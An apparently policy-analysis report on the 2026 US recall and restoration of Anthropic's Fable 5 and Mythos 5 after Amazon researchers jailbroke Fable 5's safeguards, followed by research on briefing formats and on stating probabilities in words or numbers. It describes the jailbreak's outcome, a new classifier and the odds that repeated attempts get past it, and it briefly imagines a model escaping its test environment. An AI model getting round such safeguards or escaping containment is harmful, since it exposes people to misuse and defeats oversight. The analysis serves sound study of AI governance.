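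The two sides disagree about what officials asked for. A senior White House official told Politico that the administration had spent hours begging Anthropic to cooperate. Someone familiar with the company's position said that officials never asked for cooperation and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. Nolan also reported a 90-minute deadline, but wrote that the administration had let Anthropic choose between fixing the problem and withdrawing the models. The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm, about four hours after Amodei is said to have joined the discussions, which left time for both a long attempt at persuasion and a 90-minute deadline.

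It is also unclear how thoroughly government experts had checked Amazon's finding. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the administration had reviewed it with the NSA, which believed there was enough evidence of a serious vulnerability. No second source supports this. CAISI seems to have tested the model only days earlier, but Transformer concluded that CAISI's work had little influence on the decision. Politico named seven officials who took part in the first discussions, and none came from CAISI. Its director, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, after the order.

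The order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model. The company had no quick way to check its users' nationalities, so it cut off everyone. Some export-control experts questioned whether the government could require a licence, because people use these models remotely and the rules do not cover remote access.

Two news agencies saw Lutnick's letter and described it differently. Reuters reported that he had acted because military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models. Bloomberg reported, in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (The Straits Times), that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, though he cited laws about technology that a foreign military could use for intelligence. Both descriptions may be fair, since Lutnick could have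 named a danger without explaining why these models posed it or what had changed since the launch.

### From recall to return

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic in an open letter on June 14. The next day the company's technical staff went to the Commerce Department to negotiate, and Cairncross joined them. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that its staff had met officials almost every day since the first call.

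On Friday, June 26, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations that run or protect critical infrastructure. Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) cited one unnamed source as saying that more than 100 companies and institutions would get access. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" in addressing the risks. Fable 5 remained unavailable, which Fortune (2026) took as a sign that officials were still wary of giving the public this technology, even with Anthropic's limits on it.

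On Tuesday, June 30, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on July 1, 19 days after shutting it off.

### Narrow or dangerous?

Both sides accepted that Amazon's researchers had gotten Fable 5 to do something its safeguards should have blocked, but they disagreed about how much harm other people could do with the same method.

The officials' side is harder to judge because the government has not published its technical reasons, but their alarm was understandable. Anthropic had warned for months that models of this class were too good at hacking for general release. Fable 5 was one of those models, released with safeguards to restrict its abilities, and a team outside Anthropic got past some of them within two days of the launch. An official who couldn't tell how much the method could bypass had some reason to assume the worst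 until someone showed otherwise. *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, blamed Amodei's "fear mongering" for the government's response.

Anthropic called the method narrow and its results minor. On June 12, the company said it had seen a demonstration in which the model found a few minor software flaws, all already known. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) adds that in one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. When Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same attack code.

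The company also argued that it had planned for such breaches by setting Fable's safeguards to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. Someone who got slightly past the safeguards would therefore reach only the harmless requests. In Anthropic's view, Amazon's researchers had done just that.

The comparison with other models is good evidence that the researchers did not obtain anything especially dangerous, but weaker evidence about what a skilled attacker could have obtained by the same method. Weaker models would match Fable 5 on an easy task whether or not the method also worked on hard ones. A better test would check whether the method gets Fable 5 to do tasks that Mythos 5 can do and weaker models can't. Anthropic says that the method exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its account of the tests doesn't describe such a test.

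Anthropic also complained that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of the problem. The company knew something about the finding, since Amazon had already contacted it, and it said in the same statement that it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order. But it had no written explanation of why officials considered the finding dangerous. Without one, Amodei could argue on the telephone that they had misunderstood, but he couldn't know which part of their reasoning to correct.

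The two sides also had no agreed method for measuring how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. It would score each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first two. It might score higher on how easily others could find it, since the researchers found it so quickly. Even if officials and companies agreed on all four scores, they could still disagree about whether to withdraw the model, because the draft doesn't set an acceptable level of risk.

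News coverage could blur the difference between a weak safeguard and a harmless result. In its statement of June 12, Anthropic described the software flaws as relatively simple and said that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, wrote that the company had called the jailbreaks "simple" and had said that other models had similar work-arounds. Anthropic meant that the model had revealed nothing valuable, but an official who read only the news report could conclude that anyone can get past the safeguards of any AI model, and would have had more reason for alarm.

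### Why officials lifted the controls

Officials have mostly explained lifting the export curbs by citing Anthropic's promises. Lutnick said the company had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises, according to TechCentral's *Washington backs down on Anthropic AI export curbs*. Lutnick also said the government had worked with the company for two weeks to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, but he did not publish the analysis.

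Anthropic's account has more technical detail. The company worked with the government to train a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and answers. Anthropic says the filter blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also refuses harmless requests for programming help more often. It also says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

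A 99% success rate may reassure an official more than it should. If a filter stops exactly 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Anthropic says the model may still occasionally give some information, but too little to help an attacker. The company also monitors the model for misuse, so it might notice someone making 100 attempts. The claim that Fable 5 is safe therefore depends on these further protections as well as the filter. The 99% figure also covers only the method that Amazon found.

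CAISI's verdict alone does not explain the change of policy, because Anthropic says it also applied to the old safeguards. If those were already extraordinarily strong, the verdict was a reason not to impose the controls in the first place. The officials who made the decision may not have heard the verdict by June 12, or they may have given more weight to Jassy's warning.

There was also political pressure to restore access. Transformer reported that Bessent and Wiles had pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on this, even though both had attended the meeting that led to the recall. They may have changed their minds about the finding, or wanted a better deal from the company all along.

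The filter, the promises and the pressure all came within two and a half weeks, so it is hard to tell how much each mattered. When officials allowed a partial return on June 26, they released the version with fewer safeguards first. This suggests they cared about who was using the model, not only whether someone could get past the safeguards. They could vet 100 organisations but not the whole public, so the new filter may have mattered most for Fable 5, whose users they couldn't choose.

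Insiders said the administration had also become better at judging claims that someone had jailbroken a model, according to The Economist's *Donald Trump’s AI regime is opaque, unpredictable — and unsustainable*. If they are right, officials used the evidence conceptually, in Weiss's sense, as well as instrumentally. An official who now asks what a jailbreak lets people do, and whether weaker models can do it anyway, may respond differently to the next such claim.

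### The request to limit GPT-5.6

On June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI announced that it would release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at first, instead of the full public launch it had planned. The company had shown the government what the model could do, and officials had asked for a limited release. OpenAI gave them details of the partners, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

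Gold reported that officials made the request because of the model's advanced capabilities. If that was their only reason, they treated high capability as enough to justify caution. This is a simpler basis for a decision than the one they had for Fable 5, because it doesn't require them to judge how far a particular jailbreak might go, but it could apply to almost every new leading model.

OpenAI agreed but objected publicly. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but he disliked the government "picking the customers". The company also said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

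It is debatable how voluntary OpenAI's agreement was. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. OpenAI had just watched a competitor lose its best products for two weeks, and its leaders very likely took that into account. They may also have seen good reasons to start with a small group, as Anthropic had chosen to do with Mythos Preview in April, when no official had forced it to.

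Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared a broad launch, 12 days after the limited one. The public doesn't know what officials learned in that time. Officials may have found that the safeguards worked, used the time to fix government systems, or run out of reasons to wait. Other companies would draw a different lesson from each about how to prepare for a review.

### The request about British testers

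In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to British testers until the US had reviewed them, according to a Politico report that cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official, both unnamed. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) relayed the report without independently confirming it. The White House and the two companies did not immediately respond to questions, and the report does not show that the companies complied.

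According to Politico, the administration wanted to secure American computer systems before sharing the models with partners. This makes some sense, because a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software is dangerous to anyone who hasn't yet repaired them, and giving more people access makes a leak or theft more likely. But UK AISI tests models to find weaknesses before the models are released to the public, and it had helped to test Fable 5 before launch, alongside the US government.

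With Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, officials already had a result or a demonstration and decided how to respond. The September request would affect what testers find in the first place. If the US took the full 30 days and a company kept to its launch date, British testers would have up to 30 days less to look for weaknesses. They might miss some that the developer could have fixed before release, and American officials would not hear about those.

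## Does the format of a briefing change what its reader understands and decides?

The US government's public summary of its intelligence on Iraq left out important doubts, much as happened in the hypothetical case of the model that scored 12 out of 40.

### Two versions of the Iraq estimate

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies completed a classified estimate of Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Days later the CIA released a public white paper whose main judgements came from the estimate. The Senate Intelligence Committee compared the two documents in its 2004 report on prewar intelligence.

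| Subject | Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons programmes in general | "We judge that Iraq has continued" them | "Iraq has continued" them |
| Chemical weapons | The agencies have "little specific information", but Iraq probably has at least 100 metric tons and possibly 500 | Iraq probably has "a few hundred metric tons" |
| Aluminium tubes that might be for enriching uranium | The Energy Department thinks they are probably not for that | "Some" unnamed specialists think they are probably for conventional weapons |
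| Drones | Air Force intelligence disagrees that their main purpose is chemical or biological attack | No disagreement mentioned |

The white paper kept some of the doubt, including several uses of "probably". But readers could not tell that the sceptics about the tubes included the Energy Department, which had the most expertise in enriching uranium. Naming it would have taken no more space. Secrecy may explain some of the omissions, but it hardly explains the loss of "we judge", which marked statements as opinions.

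The effect on decisions is less clear. Members of Congress could read the full classified estimate before they voted that month to authorise the use of force, but the Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read past its five-page summary. Nobody knows whether the qualifiers missing from the public version changed any votes. The full estimate was also wrong, since Iraq had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. A public summary that kept the qualifiers would have given people better reasons to doubt the estimate's conclusion, but would not have corrected it.

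### The slide about the foam

A briefing can also include a crucial doubt but make it easy to miss. When the space shuttle Columbia took off in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke loose and hit its left wing. Engineers estimated the damage while the shuttle was in orbit and presented their analysis in slides on January 24. One slide was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", which meant that their method tended to overestimate damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. The last line of the slide gave the foam's volume as 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times the volume of the 3-cubic-inch pieces used in the tests they were relying on.

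*The Columbia Evidence* recounts that Edward Tufte, a specialist in the visual display of information, criticised the slide for its six levels of headings and bullet points. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board used his analysis in its *Report Volume I* (2003). The board thought a senior manager could easily read the slide "and not realize that it addresses a life-threatening situation". It was also surprised that NASA officials repeatedly gave it similar slides instead of technical reports.

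More of the doubt disappeared as managers passed the result on by word of mouth. Don McCormack, who managed the engineering support team, summarised the analysis for the mission's managers. According to the board's transcript, he said that heat was not expected to burn through the wing, but that the size of the debris and where it had hit were very uncertain. Linda Ham, who chaired the meeting, restated this as meaning no catastrophic damage, and McCormack agreed. Columbia broke up during its return on February 1, and all seven astronauts died.

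Managers had turned down the engineers' requests for photographs of the wing by January 22, two days before the presentation, which is evidence against blaming the slide. Spaceflight Now's chronology of the flight suggests that early opinions had already led managers to expect no serious damage. Design Observer (2003) argued that PowerPoint was probably not a major contributor to the accident. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* reported that the board blamed NASA's culture as much as the foam.

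The slide also dealt with tiles, whereas the foam had broken a carbon panel on the front edge of the wing. A manager who understood every line would still not have known about the hole, but she would have learned that the tests were a poor guide to the damage, which was a good reason to ask for the photographs again. A clearer slide might therefore have led managers to reconsider the decision, but nobody can say whether it would have.

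### A daily brief for one reader

The format and delivery of the President's Daily Brief, a summary of intelligence for the US president, have changed to suit individual presidents. David Priess, a former CIA officer, tells its history in *The President's Book of Secrets* (2016). In 1961, the CIA made John F. Kennedy a booklet small enough to carry in his pocket. Lyndon Johnson received a redesigned version late in the day because he liked to read in the evening. George H. W. Bush read his with a CIA briefer in the room, George W. Bush discussed his with a briefer most mornings, and Barack Obama switched to reading his on a tablet.

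The Washington Post reported in 2018 that Donald Trump relied on spoken intelligence briefings and rarely read the written version. In May 2025, NBC News reported that his director of national intelligence was considering a video version that would resemble a Fox News broadcast.

These changes probably helped, at least by making presidents more likely to read the brief. But almost all the evidence is anecdotes from former briefers and officials. Nobody has given the same president the same news in two formats, and the presidents differed in much more than their reading habits.

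A brief that suits its reader can still mislead. In 2005, a presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction found that the daily briefs on Iraq had been more alarmist and less nuanced than the 2002 National Intelligence Estimate. Their striking headlines and constant repetition made a few sources look like many. An executive who hears about the same worrying test at five weekly meetings could similarly mistake it for five pieces of evidence.

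A clear brief may also change very little. On August 6, 2001, George W. Bush received one with a headline warning that Osama bin Laden was determined to strike in the United States. The 9/11 Commission found no sign that he and his top advisers discussed the threat of an attack inside the country again before September 11. The headline was clear, but the brief included no date or target, and no decision for the president to make.

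### What policy briefs do to beliefs

*What Difference does a Policy Brief Make?* (Beynon, Chapoy and colleagues, 2012) tested a short policy brief in a randomised experiment. The researchers invited more than 75,000 people on international development mailing lists, and 807 took part. The brief summarised research on whether farming projects improve children's nutrition. It reported little or no effect, but warned that the studies were few and weak.

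One group received a three-page brief. Another got the same brief with an opinion piece by a named expert, and a third got the same opinion piece credited to an unnamed researcher. The control group received a brief on a different subject. Participants answered questions before reading, immediately afterwards, a week later and three months later.

The brief mostly influenced people who didn't already have an opinion. Participants rated the evidence for bio-fortification (breeding crops to contain more nutrients) from 1 (weak) to 4 (very strong). The researchers thought it deserved a 1. People who formed their first opinion during the study gave it an average of 1.9, while the average among those who already had an opinion fell only from 2.7 to 2.4. *What is the impact of a policy brief?* (Masset, Gaarder and colleagues, 2013), the journal version of the study, found no evidence that the brief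 had changed existing beliefs, so the small drop may have had other causes.

The World Bank's *Do policy briefs change beliefs?* found that the brief's opinion piece made no significant difference to beliefs but made people more likely to say they would tell someone about the findings. When the piece carried the expert's name, they were also more likely to say they would send the brief on. Of the 141 people who planned to tell someone, 84 said a week later that they had. Only 26 had planned to change a policy or practice, and 9 of them said they had done so.

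A week after reading a brief on nutrition, people were less likely than the control group to have looked for other research on the topic. Beynon and colleagues suggest that the control group's brief may have been less satisfying and left people more curious. If so, an executive may ask fewer questions about a model's test results when they arrive on a neat page than on a messy one.

The experiment has serious weaknesses as a guide to briefing executives. Half the participants dropped out before the first follow-up, and the researchers relied on people's own reports of what they had done. Most participants worked for aid organisations or universities. The study was too small to detect minor differences between versions, and its inconclusive message gave readers little to act on. AI evaluators often have an inconclusive message too, so that last weakness makes the study more relevant here.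 The difference between new and settled opinions suggests that the first briefing a board receives on a danger may matter more than later ones.

### Getting lawmakers to open the email

In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) tested how lawmakers respond to information about AI. Working with a think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information with a fact sheet, and the control emails only introduced the think tank. Each type emphasised either ethics or technological competition, which made six versions. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) gives the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, caused by faulty facial recognition, as an example of a story.

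The researchers measured engagement by counting how many offices clicked a link, registered for a webinar or attended one. Expert information increased engagement by 28% over the control email, and stories increased it by 34%. These increases are relative, so if 100 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the control email, about 128 would have responded to expert information and 134 to a story. The researchers concluded that stories worked as well as expert information, and that the ethical and competitive framings worked equally well.

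Schiff and Schiff describe the stories as at least as "persuasive" as expert information, but their experiment measured attention. It doesn't show whether a legislator who clicked on the story of a wrongful arrest understood how facial recognition fails or changed their vote.

Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* describes a later study with a similar result. In four other trials, researchers emailed fact sheets to legislators and their staff. Putting the legislator's name or district in the subject line and choosing recipients by their committee helped most often, according to Penn State's *Advancing the relevance of research to policymakers during times of crisis*. The best way to get an evaluation result read may therefore have little to do with how it is written.

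Getting attention and winning support can require different messages. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found that stories can undermine state legislators' support for childcare policies. A vivid account of a model escaping its test environment might get AI evaluators a meeting with a senator but make her less willing to back the proposed remedy.

A better test of decisions would measure what legislators do about a real bill. The political scientist Adam Zelizer ran such an experiment in a southern state, where randomly chosen legislators received in-person briefings. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* presents his findings as grounds for optimism about lawmakers. But the bills concerned ordinary state business, and an in-person briefing differs from an email in more than format, since the legislator can ask questions.

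### Advice for briefing people on AI

The research organisation RAND tests AI models and advises governments. In its paper *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, Wei (2025) warns evaluators that a policymaker may have only a minute for a one-page summary. He recommends connecting the result to something the policymaker already worries about, a concrete account of how the harm would happen (a risk model) and an available policy tool, such as export controls.

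Applied to the score of 12 out of 40, the advice might produce this:

> We tested whether the model could help someone shut down a hospital's computers. It completed 12 of 40 tasks, and completing 20 would trigger our extra security measures. The testers think it can do better than this test showed. You can delay the launch by two weeks while they repeat the test.

This is about as long as the paragraph in the original example, but it gives a busy reader far more usable information. It omits the range of 18% to 45%, which could go on a second page. Its last sentence also goes beyond reporting, because the writer chose which option to present. Releasing the model to a few customers first, or launching on time with more monitoring, might be just as sensible.

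Wei also warns against comparing each model only with the previous one. If every new model looks slightly more dangerous than the last, officials may never see a result alarming enough to act on, even though the total increase is large. So a briefing should also compare each result with a fixed threshold.

Wei accepts that evaluators who choose tests by what officials already care about may end up testing abilities that are not the most worrying in isolation. A danger that is new to officials, or that no existing law covers, could then get less testing because it is hard to brief people about. Wei's advice comes from professional experience, and his talk cites no experiment showing that officials given this kind of summary make better decisions.

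ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, gives similar advice. In a May 2025 post about briefing more than 70 British lawmakers, staff member Leticia García Martínez wrote that most knew little about AI beyond occasionally using tools such as ChatGPT, and that few of their offices had anyone with time to research it. She recommended plain language and a clear explanation of what a lawmaker could do.

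The post is an advocate's account of meetings in which ControlAI asked lawmakers to support its campaign. The lawmakers who agreed to meet were probably more interested than those who didn't. There was no comparison group, so the post can't show that a different style of briefing would have done worse. Its description of how little time and knowledge lawmakers had is more useful, because ControlAI's staff could observe that directly.

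### Longer reports and better summaries

A summary can include only what the full report contains. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is one of two proposals for making AI reports more complete. It sets a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, developed after consulting 23 experts. A company that followed it would have to give the number of tasks, describe how it tried to bring out the model's abilities, and explain which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability. It would also have to describe notable disagreements about what the results meant and state how long staff had to interpret them before launch.

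These requirements would put on the record most of what the slide about the 12 out of 40 left out, including the testers' doubts if anyone disputed them. But STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the tests, so a company could describe a badly designed test in full detail and still score well.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the circumstances of a test. It proposes a card on which evaluators justify their methods and state their assumptions and limitations. They also report who they are, what they tested and how, what access they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. A reader may reasonably interpret a reassuring result differently if the evaluators had three days and the developer was paying them.

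Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to early 2025 on these nine items, from 0 for no information to 2 for thorough reporting. The average score was 0.86. Limitations scored highest, at 1.30. Access and resources averaged 0.35, and the item covering selection and payment averaged 0.15. Reports may have improved since, but at the time a careful reader often couldn't have told how independent a test was.

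More complete reports are also longer, and few executives will read 300 pages. Staufer and colleagues therefore recommend including an executive summary for non-technical readers. Whoever writes the summary can still leave out important caveats. The classified Iraq estimate recorded the agencies' disagreements, as STREAM would require, but the white paper omitted them. A company could reduce this risk by requiring the testers to approve the summary as well as the full report. The tester who suspected the model could do better than 12 out of 40 could then object to "below threshold" before the summary reached the CEO.

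### Testing a clearer AI risk report

In *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) tested whether a different kind of report changes how people choose an AI model. The RiskRAG tool uses a language model to write risk reports from existing documentation and records of real incidents. The reports rank a model's risks, connect each risk to a possible use and suggest ways to reduce that risk.

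In the main study, 38 software developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two similar models for a media company. They first chose from short descriptions, then could change their choice after reading an account of a past incident and a risk report on each model. Everyone did this twice with different pairs of models, once with RiskRAG's reports and once with the risk sections of the models' ordinary documentation.

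Developers and designers explained their choices better after reading RiskRAG's reports, according to judges who counted the risks mentioned in the explanations and rated the reasoning. Media professionals did not explain their choices significantly better, although 70% of them preferred the new reports, a higher share than in either of the other groups. Asking readers which format they prefer is therefore a poor way to find out which one helps them.

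The evidence on decisions is weaker. Among developers, 82% changed their choice of model after reading RiskRAG's reports, compared with 76% after reading the ordinary documentation, a difference of about two people. Among designers, the figures were 70% and 62%, a difference of about three people. The researchers deliberately picked models with no right choice between them, so a change of mind was not necessarily an improvement. They also write that RiskRAG made people more cautious and less confident. Developers and media professionals did become less confident after reading either kind of report, but the extra drop with RiskRAG was not statistically significant in any group.

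RiskRAG changed the content as well as the format. Its reports listed more risks and remedies than the ordinary documentation, so readers had more to mention in their explanations. To isolate the effect of format, the researchers would have had to present the same risks in both versions.

No published experiment appears to have given executives or officials different versions of an AI evaluation result and measured what they understood or decided. Schiff and Schiff studied lawmakers but measured clicks. Rao and colleagues studied how people choose between AI models, using participants recruited online. Researchers keep proposing new formats without testing them this way. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) propose an "AI Risk Report Card" for people who can act on a result, and leave the question of whether it is useful to future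 research.

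## Should a probability be given in words or in numbers?

People who brief leaders usually describe the chance of an event in words, such as "likely" or "a serious possibility". AI companies mostly do the same when they judge the risk from their models. Words feel natural, but two readers can take the same word to mean very different chances.

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies told policymakers that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the estimate, what odds the phrase was meant to convey. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent recalled answering about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the planner, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board that had agreed on the wording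 what odds they had meant, and found that their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

A vague phrase helped to confuse President Kennedy about his military advisers' view of the disastrous Bay of Pigs invasion of April 1961. That February, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the US armed forces, assessed the CIA's plan to overthrow Fidel Castro by landing Cuban exiles in Cuba. They concluded that it had "a fair chance of ultimate success". *War and Chance* (Friedman, 2019) reports that the officer who wrote the assessment later said the chiefs had put the odds at roughly three in ten. (*Vague Verbiage in Forecasting* gives 25%.) Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, recalled taking the phrase as a warning. The commandant of the Marines thought the plan should have worked, and Kennedy came to believe that the chiefs had endorsed it.

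This story is weaker evidence than it looks, though people often cite it as proof that the chiefs should have used a number. The officer gave his figure some fifteen years later, when everyone knew the outcome. The chiefs also warned in the memo that success would depend on a large popular uprising or substantial reinforcements, and that they knew the invaders' fighting ability only from second- and third-hand reports. Someone who overlooked these warnings might have overlooked "30%" too. McNamara understood the phrase correctly and still thought the plan was the best opportunity the United States would get.

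People agree much more closely on the meaning of some probability words than others. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* (1964), asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers what percentage they attached to common phrases. For "probably", 90% of the analysts chose a figure within 10 points of 75%, the most common answer. For "serious possibility", answers ranged from about 25% to 95%. Policy officers also tended to give strong words lower percentages than analysts did. For "highly likely", the most common answer was 90% among analysts and 80% among policy officers.

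The written briefing on the model that completed 12 of 40 tasks has the same weakness, because it warns that the model's true success rate "might reach the threshold". In Wark's survey the most common reading of "might" was 50%, but about four in ten policy officers gave a figure more than 10 points away from that. A tester could have written the sentence to mean a 10% chance or a 60% chance. The briefing also says the true rate is "probably" between 18% and 45%, although that range is a 95% interval. The writer may have chosen the weaker word because the testers distrusted the test, or just because it sounded right.

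### Words with fixed ranges

Kent wanted analysts to use a few words with agreed meanings. "Probable" would mean about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "probably not" would mean about 30%, give or take 10. Colleagues he called the "poets" objected that this gave language a false precision, and he gave up hope of an official list.

American and British intelligence agencies now have such lists, as does the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science. *Analytic Standards* (2015), from ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence, sets out the American list, and the UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the British one.

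| Term | American intelligence | British intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely (British: "highly likely") | 80–95% | 80–90% | Over 90% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 55–75% | Over 66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 25–35% | Under 33% |
| Very unlikely (British: "highly unlikely") | 5–20% | 10–20% | Under 10% |

A 40% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale but a "realistic possibility" on the British one. If American and British officials each used their own scale to discuss an AI model that both governments had tested, they could seem to disagree about the danger even when their estimates were the same.

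People can misinterpret probability terms even when they are given a scale that defines them. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, asked people to assign numbers to the probability terms in sentences from an IPCC report. The answers differed significantly from the panel's ranges, even among people who had the ranges in front of them. A larger study by Budescu, Por and colleagues, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), covered 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers generally took the statements to be closer to 50% than the scientists intended, which weakened both strong warnings and reassurances.

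Ho, Budescu and colleagues tested the IPCC's scale in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2015). With the IPCC's ranges available, British readers' best estimates fell inside the correct range only 27% of the time, and Australian readers' 25%. The researchers then built new scales from the way American readers naturally used the words, and between 40% and 50% of the British and Australian estimates fell inside those ranges.

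That improvement is partly automatic, because the new ranges for the strongest terms are much wider. "Very likely" starts at 65% or 75% instead of 90%, so more guesses fall inside it and the term is less informative. On one of the new scales, "likely" covers 45% to 65%, so a scientist could use it for something that will probably not happen.

A simpler remedy is to print the range next to the word every time. In the international study, the researchers randomly assigned some people to read "very likely (greater than 90%)" while others saw the word alone and a separate table. Budescu (2016) describes the combined format as highly beneficial. It adds only a few characters to an AI evaluator's report and reminds the writer what the word is supposed to mean. Writers may need the reminder, since Dhami (2018) found that intelligence analysts ignore some of the terms on their official scales and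 may use others in their own way. The climate studies tested members of the public, who had less reason than an executive to read carefully but probably had more time to do so.

### The case against numbers

If readers need the range anyway, a writer could give only the number, but many agencies refuse to. The US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts in 2015 that it "does not condone" percentages for likelihood. The UK Government explains that most intelligence judgements are not based on quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% could look more precise than it is.

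This objection applies strongly to AI risk. The score of 12 out of 40 is a measurement that anyone can check by recounting the tasks, but the chance that the model would reach the threshold in a better test is someone's opinion. If a briefing gave the score as "30%" and the chance as "35%", they would look like the same kind of figure, and an executive might give the opinion as much weight as the measurement.

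Another objection is that people don't think about such questions in numbers, so asking them for a number is like asking them to work in a foreign language. Numbers may also leave the question unsettled. In April 2011, President Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound they were watching in Pakistan. As Friedman recounts, the head of the CIA's bin Laden unit said 95%, the agency's deputy director said about 60%, and teams told to be sceptical gave estimates as low as 30% or 40%. Obama reportedly said that the discussion had given him "not more certainty but more confusion".

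His advisers did disagree, though, and the numbers let him see it. Kent's board had disagreed at least as much in 1951, but nobody could have known that from reading its estimate. An executive who hears 15% from one tester and 60% from another can ask what each knows that the other doesn't, but she has no reason to ask if both say "a serious possibility".

### What officials did with numbers

Some people fear that numbers give a guess false precision, making it look like solid knowledge. If so, officials who receive numbers should be more willing to act and less interested in finding out more. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), tested this on 407 national security officials in two advanced military education programmes. Most were American officers around the rank of colonel, and a quarter were civilians from intelligence agencies,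 the State Department and similar bodies.

The officials read about imaginary decisions. In one, the Islamic State was holding three American aid workers in Syria, and special forces had rehearsed a rescue. The researchers randomly assigned each official to read the chances in words or in numbers:

| Judgement | In words | In numbers |
|---|---|---|
| The hostages are at the suspected site | Likely | 65% |
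| If they are, the soldiers can bring them out alive | Very likely | 80% |
| American soldiers will be wounded or killed | Even chance | 50% |
| The raid will wound or kill civilians | Unlikely | 35% |

Everyone then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they supported the raid, and how strongly they supported waiting for more information.

Among 199 officials who read only this scenario, numbers made people more cautious. Average support for the raid was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while average support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. These differences are sizeable, but officials who read numbers still supported the raid on average, since 4.52 is above the midpoint of the scale.

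The evidence from the main sample of 208 officials is weaker. They read three scenarios (the rescue, a drone strike and a proposal to help another country's forces fight insurgents), each in an optimistic, neutral or pessimistic version. Across all of them, numbers lowered support for action by 0.10 points, which could easily be chance. The only statistically significant drop, of 0.92 points, was in the neutral version of the rescue, which the 199 officials also read. So the experiment gives fairly good evidence that numbers made officials more cautious about that raid, but little evidence that they do so in general. Among 1,458 members of the public, numbers did lower support on average, by 0.45 points.

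The raid may be unusual because of how Friedman and colleagues turned words into numbers. They replaced "unlikely" with 35%, but they cite earlier research in which people took the word to mean about 16% on average. Officials who read the number may therefore have seen a risk to civilians about twice as high as officials who read the word imagined. The same research put "likely" at 69% and "very likely" at 85%. Someone who read the words that way would give the rescue a 59% chance of finding the hostages and bringing them out alive (0.69 × 0.85), while the numbers version implied 52% (0.65 × 0.80). The officials who read words also saw the seven permitted terms arranged along a line, which may have brought their interpretations closer to the researchers' numbers.

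If this explanation is right, numbers calm readers only by correcting the impression the words gave, and would make them bolder where the words had sounded worse than the writer meant. Either way, the results count against the fear that numbers rush officials into action, because numbers did not significantly increase the officials' support for acting in any of the scenarios.

Unlike the officials in the experiment, who lost nothing by waiting, an executive deciding whether to launch an AI model usually costs her company money if she waits.

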